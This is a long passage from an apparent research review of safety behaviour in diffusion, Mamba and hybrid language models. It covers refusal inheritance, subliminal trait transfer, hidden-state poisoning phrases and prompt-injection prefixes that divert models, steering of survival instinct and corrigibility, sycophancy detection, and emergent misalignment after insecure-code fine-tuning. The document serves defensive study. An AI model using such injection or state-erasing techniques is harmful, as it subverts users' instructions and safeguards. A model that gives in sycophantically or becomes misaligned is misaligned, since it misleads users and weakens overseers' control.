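Google's model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, describes safety testing but gives no rates. Google tested the model, without safety filters, for content such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. The card reports "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals, and says that DiffusionGemma, like Gemma 4, did much better than the older Gemma 3 and 3n. It also refers to results "across all model sizes", although it covers only one size, so Google may have adapted the wording from its description of the Gemma 4 family. The card indicates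 that Google found no large problem, but it doesn't show whether the conversion made the model more or less likely to refuse.

The closest published comparison measures how easily a second model can monitor the two. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) used tests in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answer and tries to infer something about how the model reached that answer, such as whether a change to the prompt influenced it. The monitor did about equally well on both models. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning, which normally makes monitoring harder, so the difference in length probably doesn't explain the similar scores.

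These tests have little to do with refusal. They also cover the diffusion process only partly, because the answers ran over many blocks and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks from left to right, much as Gemma 4 writes tokens. Engels and colleagues dropped the one test built around misconduct because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so the monitor had nothing to detect. They list a general comparison of the two models' behavior as an open problem.

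*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) reports a small independent comparison of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 that also leaves out safety. With about 30 prompts per task, the two models were about equally accurate on school mathematics, factual questions and structured output. The researchers call Gemma 4 DiffusionGemma's matched sibling, but the two are not strictly matched. DiffusionGemma has had a great deal of extra training, so any difference in behavior could come from the data used in that training rather than from the diffusion objective.

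### One set of weights, two ways of writing

DiffusionGemma partly avoids this problem. Its weights still fit the original Gemma 4 architecture, so the same model can also write one token at a time from left to right. Google DeepMind ran its capability tests both ways. The scores below are for models that reason before answering.

| Test | Gemma 4, left to right | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
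|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

The first two columns use different weights but generate text the same way, so the gap between them shows the effect of the extra training. The last two columns use the same weights, so the gap between them shows the effect of generating text by diffusion. In mathematics, the extra training lowered the score by 4.1 points and diffusion lowered it by another 15.1. In programming, the extra training had the larger effect, lowering the score by 5.7 points, and diffusion lowered it by another 2.3.

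Running a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks under the same three conditions would split any change in refusal in the same way. DiffusionGemma reads its prompt from left to right with the same weights in both modes, so its activations over the prompt should be identical, as should the output of a harm probe applied to them. If the model refused less often in one mode, the cause would therefore have to be how it writes the response, not whether it detected that the request was harmful.

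Diffusion could make a difference because it lets the model revise words within the current block. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before explaining. Its top prediction was 9 at first, but three passes later, with the reasoning filled in, it had changed to the correct answer, 8. In other cases the model committed to a wrong answer early and never corrected it. The model might similarly revise a word of agreement at the start of a harmful answer, but only until the block is finished, because it cannot change earlier blocks.

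The second stage of training rewarded answers written by diffusion, and the conversion may have damaged the model's leftover ability to write left to right. A higher failure rate for left-to-right writing in this comparison would therefore not show that autoregressive writing is less safe in general.

### Replacing attention with Mamba layers

Conversion to a hybrid changes the backbone and leaves the objective alone. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, turned chat models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, into hybrids that keep a quarter of their attention layers. The method depends on a similarity between attention and recurrence. Without the softmax, the output of an attention layer for one channel is

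$$y_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,Q_t^\top\sum_{s\le t}K_s v_s$$

Here $Q_t$ is the current token's query, $K_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value of token $s$, and $d$ is the key dimension. As in linear attention, the layer can keep the sum as a running state, $h_t=h_{t-1}+K_t v_t$, which has the same form as Mamba's update. The key corresponds to $B_t$, the value to the input $x_t$, and the query to $C_t$.

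The researchers could therefore copy the weights that compute keys, values and queries into the corresponding parts of a Mamba layer. A plain running total performs poorly because it never discards old information and lacks the softmax, which matters a great deal in attention. So they added two components that have no counterpart in attention, the decay rates $A$ and a small network that computes the step size $\Delta_t$, and trained the new layers to use them.

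The researchers replaced the attention layers gradually, first half of them and then half of the remainder, with training after each round. They kept the transformer's feed-forward layers frozen. They trained the hybrid to predict text that the transformer had generated and to bring its probabilities for every possible next token closer to the transformer's. In a final stage, they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, with a penalty for moving away from the transformer's preferences. The whole process used 20 billion tokens, about 0.13 percent of the 15 trillion used to pretrain Llama 3. The hybrid matched the original transformer on standard chat benchmarks.

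A later recipe ties the hybrid to its source even more closely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, replaced attention with linear attention in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 chat models. After copying the attention weights, they trained the new layers to reproduce the transformer's internal activations by minimizing

$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{T}\,\big\lVert U^{(\ell)}_{\text{transformer}}-U^{(\ell)}_{\text{hybrid}}\big\rVert^2$$

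where $U^{(\ell)}$ holds the activations after the attention or linear-attention step in layer $\ell$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. This step used 100 million tokens. Another 600 million went into matching the transformer's output probabilities, this time with all the weights free to change.

The training text was a general web mixture, which probably contains few examples of a model refusing a harmful request. Refusal would then have to carry over through the copied weights and through training to match the original model on unrelated text. It might carry over for short prompts but not for long ones. Li and colleagues found that losing attention layers barely changed scores on common-sense tests with short prompts but sharply reduced recall from long texts. With a quarter of the attention layers left, the recall score fell from 94.5 to 85.8 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5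 and from 87.4 to 54.1 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

### Inherited safety features

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that safety features survive conversion. It found that diffusion models built from Qwen2.5, including Dream, largely keep the same safety-related neurons as their source.

The training method for distilled hybrids gives a reason to expect something similar. Bosco and Srinivasan needed a rotation to carry a refusal direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba because the two models had been trained separately. A hybrid made with Li and colleagues' method starts with its source transformer's coordinates and is then trained to keep them, so the transformer's refusal direction might well work in it without rotation, unless the last stage of training moves the activations too far. Such a match would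 be evidence that the hybrid inherited its representation from the transformer. Testing the more interesting claim, that recurrent models arrive at the same representation on their own, requires models trained from scratch.

Inheritance need not be complete, and conversion can add weaknesses too, such as Dream's vulnerability to fill-in inputs.

### Traits carried by training data

Models can also inherit behavior from text that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen even when the text has no visible connection to the behavior, and named the effect subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the animal. A student model trained on the numbers picked up the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect in that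 work required teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains this requirement by the fact that, if two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move its weights toward the teacher's.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and measured how likely a student was to name the teacher's favorite animal. A run counted as a success if the student scored higher than every control student trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

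| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Subliminal learning can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. The last column covers only the successful runs, so it overstates the typical effect between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues describe the last row as transfer between architectures, but Pythia and OLMo are both autoregressive transformers. No published study appears to have tested subliminal learning between a transformer and a state-space model, or between an autoregressive model and a diffusion model.

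Current evidence about the mechanism suggests that subliminal learning would be weak between separately trained models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the training data kept the student from acquiring the trait, and removing the corresponding direction from a trained student eliminated nearly all of the effect. Such directions don't line up in separately trained models.

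A converted hybrid begins with most of its teacher's weights and then learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that learning from probabilities passed on preferences more consistently than learning from sampled numbers, and with less training. A hybrid distilled from a sycophantic transformer could therefore become sycophantic too, even if the training text contains no flattery. This extrapolates from animal preferences in small models, and the effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappears when all the weights are trained. However, Tang and colleagues produced it in a Pythia model while training all the weights, so LoRA is not essential.

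### Shared descent and independence

The name of an architecture is thus a poor guide to how independent a model is. DiffusionGemma writes by diffusion, but it started from Gemma 4's weights, so it is a less independent checker of Gemma 4's answers than it looks. A Mamba hybrid distilled from Llama 3 has the same problem when it checks Llama 3. Falcon-Mamba would be a better candidate because of its descent, though it too may share training data with the model it checks. That data may include text written by other models, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

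Among the transformers that Chang and colleagues compared, fine-tuned copies of one pretraining run had more similar jailbreak failures than models from separate runs on the same data. A converted model shares a pretraining run with its source, which should make their failures more similar, but its new layers or objective and its extra training should make them less so. No one appears to have published a measurement of how similar the failures of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are, or those of Llama 3 and its Mamba hybrid.

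## Memory loss in Mamba, Jamba and Nemotron

When developers replace a model's attention layers with Mamba layers, the new model may keep the original's weaknesses and gain one that the original could not have had. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that some short phrases make a Mamba model lose information from earlier in its input. This can happen because of how Mamba stores text, much as the fill-in weakness comes from how masked diffusion models write. Training determines which phrases cause the loss. It is less clear how often memory loss causes failures that a transformer would avoid, partly because a scoring error distorted some of the results.

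### How a phrase can erase the state

At every token, Mamba's old state shrinks by the decay factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$. With $A=-1$, a single step of size 5 leaves less than 1 percent of it, and the share that survives a phrase of $L$ tokens is

$$e^{-(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_L)}$$

Six tokens with a step size of 1 leave 0.25 percent of the earlier state, so a phrase can clear the state even if no single token has an extreme step size. The layer keeps no other copy of what it loses. Gu and Dao intended large steps to clear the state so that a model could drop irrelevant history, for instance at the boundary between two unrelated documents. The risk is that text from a third party can trigger the same reset.

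In a transformer, by contrast, a new phrase adds entries to the cache without changing the old ones. The phrase can draw attention away from the original tokens, but the model can still attend to them when answering a later question.

Le Mercier and colleagues express the risk as a bound. Suppose every token in a phrase shrinks the state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size, and the last token adds an input of size $m$. The new input then outweighs what remains of the old state, whose original size was $\lVert h\rVert$, once

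$$L>\frac{\log(\lVert h\rVert/m)}{-\log\rho}$$

If the state starts ten times as large as the new input, this takes 22 tokens at $\rho=0.9$ and one token at $\rho=0.05$. The bound is correct, but it isn't specific to harmful phrases. $A$ is normally negative and step sizes are always positive, so all text shrinks the state, and a long enough harmless passage would also meet the condition. Experiments are needed to test whether a short phrase can meet it in enough layers to matter.

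A six-token sequence can overwrite the state of Mamba's first layer. One search looked for sequences that would leave the layer in a similar state whether or not an abstract came before them, and the best reached a cosine similarity of 0.997 between the two states. A stronger search found sequences that overwrote the state even more thoroughly, but most of them harmed recall less than ordinary English phrases did. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough to make the model forget, and it may not be why the English phrases harm recall.

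*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) provides the best evidence that step sizes control Mamba's memory. The paper tested two Mamba-2 models by giving them a name, then a long phone book, and asking for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models needed to store only one number, so state size should not have limited them. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. On long phone books, marking the right entry with one extra word more than doubled the accuracy of one of the models, which has 8 billion parameters.

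The researchers then copied the step sizes for the number's ten digits from the marked version to the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to that of the marked version, and copying in the other direction removed the gain. Recall became almost perfect when they increased these step sizes and fell almost to zero when they reduced them. Without the mark, the models took nearly ten layers to detect that an entry was relevant, and several more layers passed before the step sizes reflected this. By then, some of the layers that store the number had already run.

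Yarden and colleagues changed the step sizes of tokens that the model should have stored. A comparable test of memory loss would give a harmful phrase ordinary step sizes and check whether recall returns. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) comes closer to testing erasure. It reports that inputs optimized to lower the decay factor from 0.98 to 0.32 reduced accuracy by 42 to 53 percentage points on tasks that included recall and mathematics.

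### Testing recall

Le Mercier and colleagues built a test called RoBench-25 to measure the effect on behavior. It uses 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers, with two true-or-false questions about each. A prompt contains a target abstract, one of seven phrases (or none), six other abstracts, and then the questions. Some versions also tell the model at the start to ignore any instruction to forget, or tell it before the questions to remember the target abstract. The score is 0 for guessing or worse and 1 for perfect accuracy, so 75 percent accuracy scores 0.5.

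The main comparison is between Mamba and the transformer Pythia, each with 2.8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They are closely matched, with the same training text, tokenizer and training length of 300 billion tokens. The table gives scores for prompts with the reminder but without the warning.

| Model | Backbone | No phrase | Phrases 1 to 6 | Phrase 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Recurrent | 0.275 | 0.083–0.217 | 0.000 (scoring error) |
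| Mamba-2 | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.058–0.192 | 0.267 |
| Pythia | Attention | 0.058 | 0.000–0.217 | 0.079 |
| Jamba 1.7 Mini | Both | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Both | 0.892 | 0.900–1.000 | 0.683 |

Mamba scored zero after the seventh phrase because the scoring program cut the first letter off every answer and marked them all wrong. An appendix to the paper documents the error and gives a corrected accuracy of 59.7 percent over all four versions of the prompt, compared with 61.5 percent with no phrase. The seventh phrase therefore had almost no effect. With the other six, accuracy averaged 55.6 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, so these phrases removed about half of Mamba's small advantage over guessing.

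The paper contrasts a 71 percent drop in Mamba's score with a 58 percent rise in Pythia's. But Pythia's initial score of 0.058 means it answered only about 53 percent of the questions correctly, so it had almost no ability to lose. The test shows that the phrases harm Mamba, but it cannot show that they would not harm a transformer of the same size and training that could do the task.

Mamba-2 has the same problem. The researchers used a language model to search for more damaging phrases, and 37 of the 95 they tried lowered Mamba-2's score to zero. Without any phrase, Mamba-2 answered only 55.8 percent of 240 questions correctly, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

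The most damaging phrases imitated a finished answer, and this format mattered more than their meaning. The worst phrase for Mamba lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and a version with the opposite meaning still lowered it by 5.4. Step sizes could explain this, because they can be large whatever a phrase means. A simpler possible explanation is that a model without fine-tuning treats the text before a finished answer as no longer relevant.

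The scoring error also weakens the paper's account of where the damage occurs. In ten middle layers, a larger output just after the phrase correlated with a lower recall score, most strongly in layer 29 (−0.97). Replacing the false zero with 0.194, the score that matches the corrected average accuracy, changes the correlation to about −0.5. A monitor that used this measure alone would give its strongest warning for one of the least harmful phrases.

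In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) trained a detector on a richer set of Mamba's internal outputs. It reached an F1 score of 99.3 percent on résumés with such phrases inserted, and averaged 91.6 percent when the phrases differed in structure from those in training. The detector could be useful, but detecting a phrase does not show that the phrase erased anything from the model's memory.

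### Why hybrids remember more

None of the seven phrases affected Jamba's recall. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, did at least as well with the first six phrases as with no phrase. The seventh lowered its accuracy from about 95 to 84 percent. The same phrase triggered the scoring error in Mamba and several transformers, so the error may also explain part of this drop. If it had affected every answer, accuracy would have been near zero.

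Attention layers plausibly explain this resilience, because they can retrieve the target abstract even if the Mamba layers have lost it. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested this by switching off attention in an earlier Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, another hybrid. Without attention, none of the models could find a statement planted in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Recall was nearly perfect even when only about 15 percent of the attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, were kept. Switching off part of a trained model also disturbs the layers after it, so the recurrent layers may store more than this experiment suggests.

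A hybrid converted from a transformer also relied mainly on its attention heads for recall. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2 that keeps 20 attention heads and replaces the other 492 with state-space heads. Only 5 of the 492 replacements were as important for recall as the attention heads. If a hybrid barely uses its recurrent state for exact recall, erasing that state should have little effect on its performance on a test like RoBench-25.

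The protection may not extend to every use of memory. In *Retrievit* (2026), a controlled comparison on artificial tasks, hybrids were better than transformers at retrieving short sequences but worse at retrieving items by position. Jamba and Nemotron also had instruction training, which Mamba and Pythia lacked. Le Mercier and colleagues found that three instruction-tuned transformers also resisted the phrases, so training could explain some of the hybrids' resilience. Testing a pure Mamba model with the same instruction training would help separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

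One optimized sequence, which contained a special token that marks the end of a text, reduced the scores of Jamba, Mamba and the transformer Pythia to zero. The three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it, and Nemotron still scored 0.958 with the special token. Because Pythia failed too, the researchers do not treat this as a failure specific to recurrent models. The scoring error produced Mamba's zero for the token on its own and may have affected the other zeros.

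### Lost instructions and prompt injection

Memory loss matters for safety because developers often put instructions and safeguards at the start of the context. If a later document erased them from the state, a Mamba model would continue as if they had never been given. Such text can have a large effect, as it did when Arditi and colleagues tested Llama 2 with and without its default system prompt. Refusals learned in safety fine-tuning are less exposed because they are stored in the weights, which no input can erase. But a model could still lose an earlier message showing that a later, innocent-looking request had a harmful purpose.

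In RoBench-25, the reminder just before the questions raised Mamba's average accuracy with the first six phrases from 53.8 to 57.4 percent when there was no warning at the start. Adding the warning raised accuracy by about two points without the reminder, but lowered it by about two points when the reminder was present. Repeating important instructions near the end of a prompt may therefore help more than putting a stronger warning at the beginning.

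Le Mercier and colleagues connect memory loss to prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or a résumé, to divert it from the user's task. They placed different kinds of text before an injected request and scored how well the model carried out that request, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Text before the injected request | Jamba 1.7 Mini | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
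|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Formatting characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| Call to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Imitation of a finished answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The researchers conclude from the first and last rows that the added text exploits a weakness of Mamba layers. Adding all three kinds of text raised Jamba's score by 52 percent and the smaller Llama's by 27 percent, but lowered the larger Llama's by 39 percent. The fourth row weakens their conclusion, because imitating a finished answer raised the scores of Jamba and the larger Llama by about 46 percent each. Jamba's score rose more in absolute terms, but the models also differ in training data and fine-tuning.

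Memory loss does not obviously explain Jamba's result either. Similar phrases left its recall of an abstract intact, so it could apparently still retrieve the earlier text. Its attention layers may preserve facts better than they preserve the priority of the user's instructions, or its instruction training may have made it easier to divert.

Neither experiment measures refusal. RoBench-25's questions are about harmless research papers, and the injected requests were ordinary tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. Attention might also protect refusal less than it protects recall. In the hybrid Zamba2, Bosco and Srinivasan weakened refusal far more by removing the refusal direction from the output of the Mamba layers than from that of the attention layers. To test refusal directly, researchers could give a hybrid a safety instruction that changes its answers, then add either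 one of these phrases or a harmless passage of the same length. They could then compare how often the model refuses harmful requests in each case.

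## Sycophancy and other traits in recurrent and hybrid models

Researchers have studied refusal in recurrent and hybrid models far more closely than any other safety behavior. The evidence on sycophancy and similar traits comes mainly from one early steering study, one probing study that included a hybrid, and a few fine-tuning experiments. None of these studies was designed to compare how often a recurrent model and a transformer with the same training give in to a mistaken user.

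### Steering seven traits in Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied steering methods developed for transformers to Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and RWKV-5 with 7 billion. They tested sycophancy, refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction or changes from developers), hallucination, survival instinct, coordination with other AIs, and a preference for immediate rewards. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

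Every question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. The researchers computed a steering vector the same way as a refusal direction, except that they read activations at the answer letter and contrasted answers with and without the trait instead of harmful and harmless prompts. They then added this vector, scaled by a factor usually between −3 and 3, and measured how much the probability of the answer showing the trait changed.

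The best comparison is between Mamba and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, because both were pretrained on the same dataset and fine-tuned on the same chat data. The effects were modest in both models. The largest change in probability was 0.15 for Mamba, on survival instinct, and 0.2 for BTLM, on hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal barely changed in either model. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many of the traits.

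That gap is weak evidence that recurrent models are harder to steer. The researchers did not scale the vectors to a common length, so the same multiplier could push one model harder than the other. They also reported whichever layer had the largest effect at each multiplier, which tends to exaggerate small effects.

RWKV-5's sycophancy and refusal changed less than Llama 2's, but more predictably. In Llama 2, a stronger intervention sometimes had a smaller effect. Architecture is only one possible reason for the difference, because Llama 2 had received Meta's safety fine-tuning while RWKV-5 had only general chat training.

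Recurrent models also offer a second place to intervene, the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference from the state and added it there. Adding it once can influence a whole response, although the effect fades as fast as the state's other contents. In one demonstration, they took the difference between RWKV-5's states after an instruction to use French and after one to write in English, and added it to the model's state once, just before the response. The model then wrote its story about dogs in French.

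On the seven traits, steering the state and the running vector together usually worked slightly better than steering the running vector alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, probably because steering the running vector already changes the state in later layers.

More recent work has steered state-space models to improve their performance. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations in one layer of a small Mamba model by 2 or 5, then applied the same procedure to other state-space models. They report an average gain of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks covering question answering, long contexts and instruction following. None of the benchmarks tested sycophancy, refusal or corrigibility.

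It is also unclear how well this method would suit a single trait. In the small Mamba model, it amplified 590 of the layer's 768 activation subspaces, which is closer to amplifying the whole layer than to steering along one direction. The reported gains are also inconsistent. The text reports a 17.5 percent improvement on the instruction-following benchmark, but a later table lists 72.5 percent accuracy both with and without steering.

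### Models trained to give false answers

A sycophantic model may repeat a user's wrong answer even when its activations encode the right one. Paulo and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover the right answer in a related situation. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks with two possible answers to answer correctly when the prompt contained one character's name and to make systematic errors when it contained another's. They then trained probes on easy questions with the first name and tested them on hard questions with the second.

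The probes worked about as well on Mamba as on the transformer, BTLM. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and a difference of averages had 0.78 and 0.75. Results varied widely by task. On Mamba, the difference of averages scored 0.98 for sentiment but 0.49, no better than guessing, for modular addition, which the model had barely learned. The summary table gives 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for BTLM with another type of probe, but BTLM's results on the eleven tasks average 0.71, so Mamba's apparent advantage there is probably due to a copying error.

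The researchers also built a detector that flagged unusual patterns in the probes' outputs, to catch the model switching to false answers. With logistic regression, its AUROC was 0.79 on Mamba and 0.84 on BTLM.

All of these probes read the running vector, not the recurrent state. The running vector can therefore contain enough information for a probe to detect that an answer is false, even in a model with no attention.

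### Sycophancy in a Falcon hybrid

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) reached a different conclusion about Falcon-H1R-7B, a hybrid of attention and Mamba-2 that writes out its reasoning before answering. It compared Falcon-H1R-7B with three transformers distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and two on Qwen.

Each conversation built up personal or emotional pressure before the user asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. In one, the user described how a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, asked which geological events are most common at plate boundaries, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The Llama model favored the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it wrote a sentence about the village. Duszenko kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without pressure,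 so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the wrong answers.

To find the sentences that mattered, Duszenko had the model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence $s_k$ and 20 times from just after it:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k)=\text{accuracy from before } s_k-\text{accuracy from after } s_k$$

A sentence's importance is the drop in the share of correct continuations from before the sentence to after it. If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before it and 5 of 20 after it, its importance is 0.55. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5, and a correct anchor if it is −0.5 or lower. Duszenko used linear probes to distinguish the two kinds from the activations at the end of each sentence. A simpler classifier used only the words of the text, weighted by distinctiveness. Some comparisons used a looser threshold of 0.2.

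| Model | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.2 | Word classifier, threshold 0.2 | Variance explained in strength of lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 84.6% | 91.9% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Falcon-H1R, 7 billion | 79.3% | 67.2% | 75.9% | 58% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 76.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 54% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 73.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% | 48% |

The first three columns give balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50 percent. The last column shows how well a small neural network used the activations to predict how strongly the model favored the correct answer over the user's.

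At the looser threshold, the word classifier beat the probe by 8.7 points on Falcon, but the probe beat the classifier by 15.2 points on Llama. Duszenko infers that Falcon stores information about sycophancy in its Mamba state, which the probes could not access. But Duszenko never probed that state, and the study's other results suggest a simpler explanation.

Falcon's running vector contains some of the information. At the stricter threshold, the probe did better on Falcon than on either Qwen model. The small neural network explained 58 percent of the variance in the strength of Falcon's lean, compared with 14 percent for a linear model, so the information may be in a form that a linear probe captures poorly.

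The layer results also conflict. Duszenko writes that only layer 15 had any signal and that layers 21, 27 and 34 scored exactly 50 percent, but the 79.3 percent in the table comes from layer 34. A classifier that puts every example in the same class scores exactly 50 percent, so some of these probes may have failed to train.

The word classifier used the words, while the probe used a single vector from the end of the sentence. Falcon's sycophancy may be easy to recognize from its phrasing, without any hidden signal elsewhere. Falcon was also the only one of the four models trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, which could have changed both its phrasing and its activations.

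The model's structure also makes a completely hidden signal unlikely. A Mamba state can influence the next word only through the output its layer adds to the running vector. The state could hold a bias toward the user's answer that has no effect yet, but the bias must pass through the running vector to affect the text.

The labels may be unreliable too. The importances of all the sentences in a response add up to the accuracy before the first sentence minus the accuracy after the last, so their sum cannot exceed 1. Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses from the Llama model, almost three per response. For that count to be right, accuracy would have to drop sharply and recover repeatedly. The Llama model also judged its own answers, so grading errors may have created some of these apparent changes.

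A direct test would be to train probes on the running vector, the fresh output of each layer and the Mamba state at the same tokens. The state contains many more numbers, so a probe could more easily fit noise in it, and the test would need a control with shuffled labels. Researchers could also copy the state from a conversation with pressure into one without it and see whether the answer changes. For now, the results give developers a reason to recheck a linear probe when they move from a transformer to a hybrid, and to compare it with a monitor that reads the text.

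### How often models give in

Duszenko's study is about detecting sycophancy and does not establish whether Falcon is sycophantic more often than the transformers. No one appears to have published a sycophancy rate for diffusion models. LLaDA or DiffusionGemma might settle on the user's answer in an early pass or move away from it in a later one, but no published experiment shows which is more common.

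Post-training probably affects sycophancy more than the backbone does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages. Every post-trained model showed a tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected, which was largely absent from the base models. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A difference in sycophancy between a hybrid and a transformer would therefore be weak evidence of a backbone effect unless both had the same post-training.

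### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. If state-space layers limited how far the effects of such training spread, the choice of backbone would matter for safety.

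One hybrid has shown almost no effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, on questions outside the training topic. If $r$ is the rate of misbehavior before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after it, their score is

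$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

For example, a rise from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5 because it is half of the possible increase. The table shows average scores for five of the models. The other three, all transformers, had overall scores of 0.217 to 0.236.

| Model | Backbone | Overall | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion | Attention | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Attention | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
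| Qwen3, 32 billion | Attention | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Attention | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | Both | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training method missed much of the hybrid. They used LoRA to add weights to the feed-forward parts of all 64 layers and the attention parts of the 16 full-attention layers, but left the recurrent parts of the other 48 layers unchanged.

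This may not be the whole explanation, because other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in transformers with a single, very small LoRA adapter. Qwen3.8's coherence and general ability also hardly changed, so the fine-tuning may have had little effect overall. Checking whether the model had learned the narrow task would help show whether it resisted misalignment or the training was ineffective. Recent post-training could matter too, since Gemma 4, the other newest model, had the second-lowest score.

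A closely related hybrid did become misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. They had GPT-5.4 score how harmful or malicious the model's answers were, from 0 to 100. When they added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, the average score varied by about 70 points between versions of the same question, so at least some versions drew severely misaligned answers.

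In the hybrid, as in the transformers, prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data led to more harmful answers. Across groups of ordinary chat prompts, the correlation between distance and the harmfulness score was −0.86 for Qwen3.5, −0.84 for Gemma 3 and −0.65 for Olmo 3.1. Li and colleagues do not discuss architecture, but their results show that a hybrid backbone does not prevent emergent misalignment. The contrast with Qwen3.8 could come from training all the weights instead of using LoRA, differences between the two Qwen generations, or the different tests.

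An informal experiment on the hybrid Nemotron-3-Nano found almost no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, even when the training changed all the weights. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Mamba layers, because 23 of the model's 52 layers are mixture-of-experts layers, each of which uses only a few of its 128 specialized subnetworks for each token (NVIDIA, 2025). Some earlier work found that small transformers with such layers also resist emergent misalignment.

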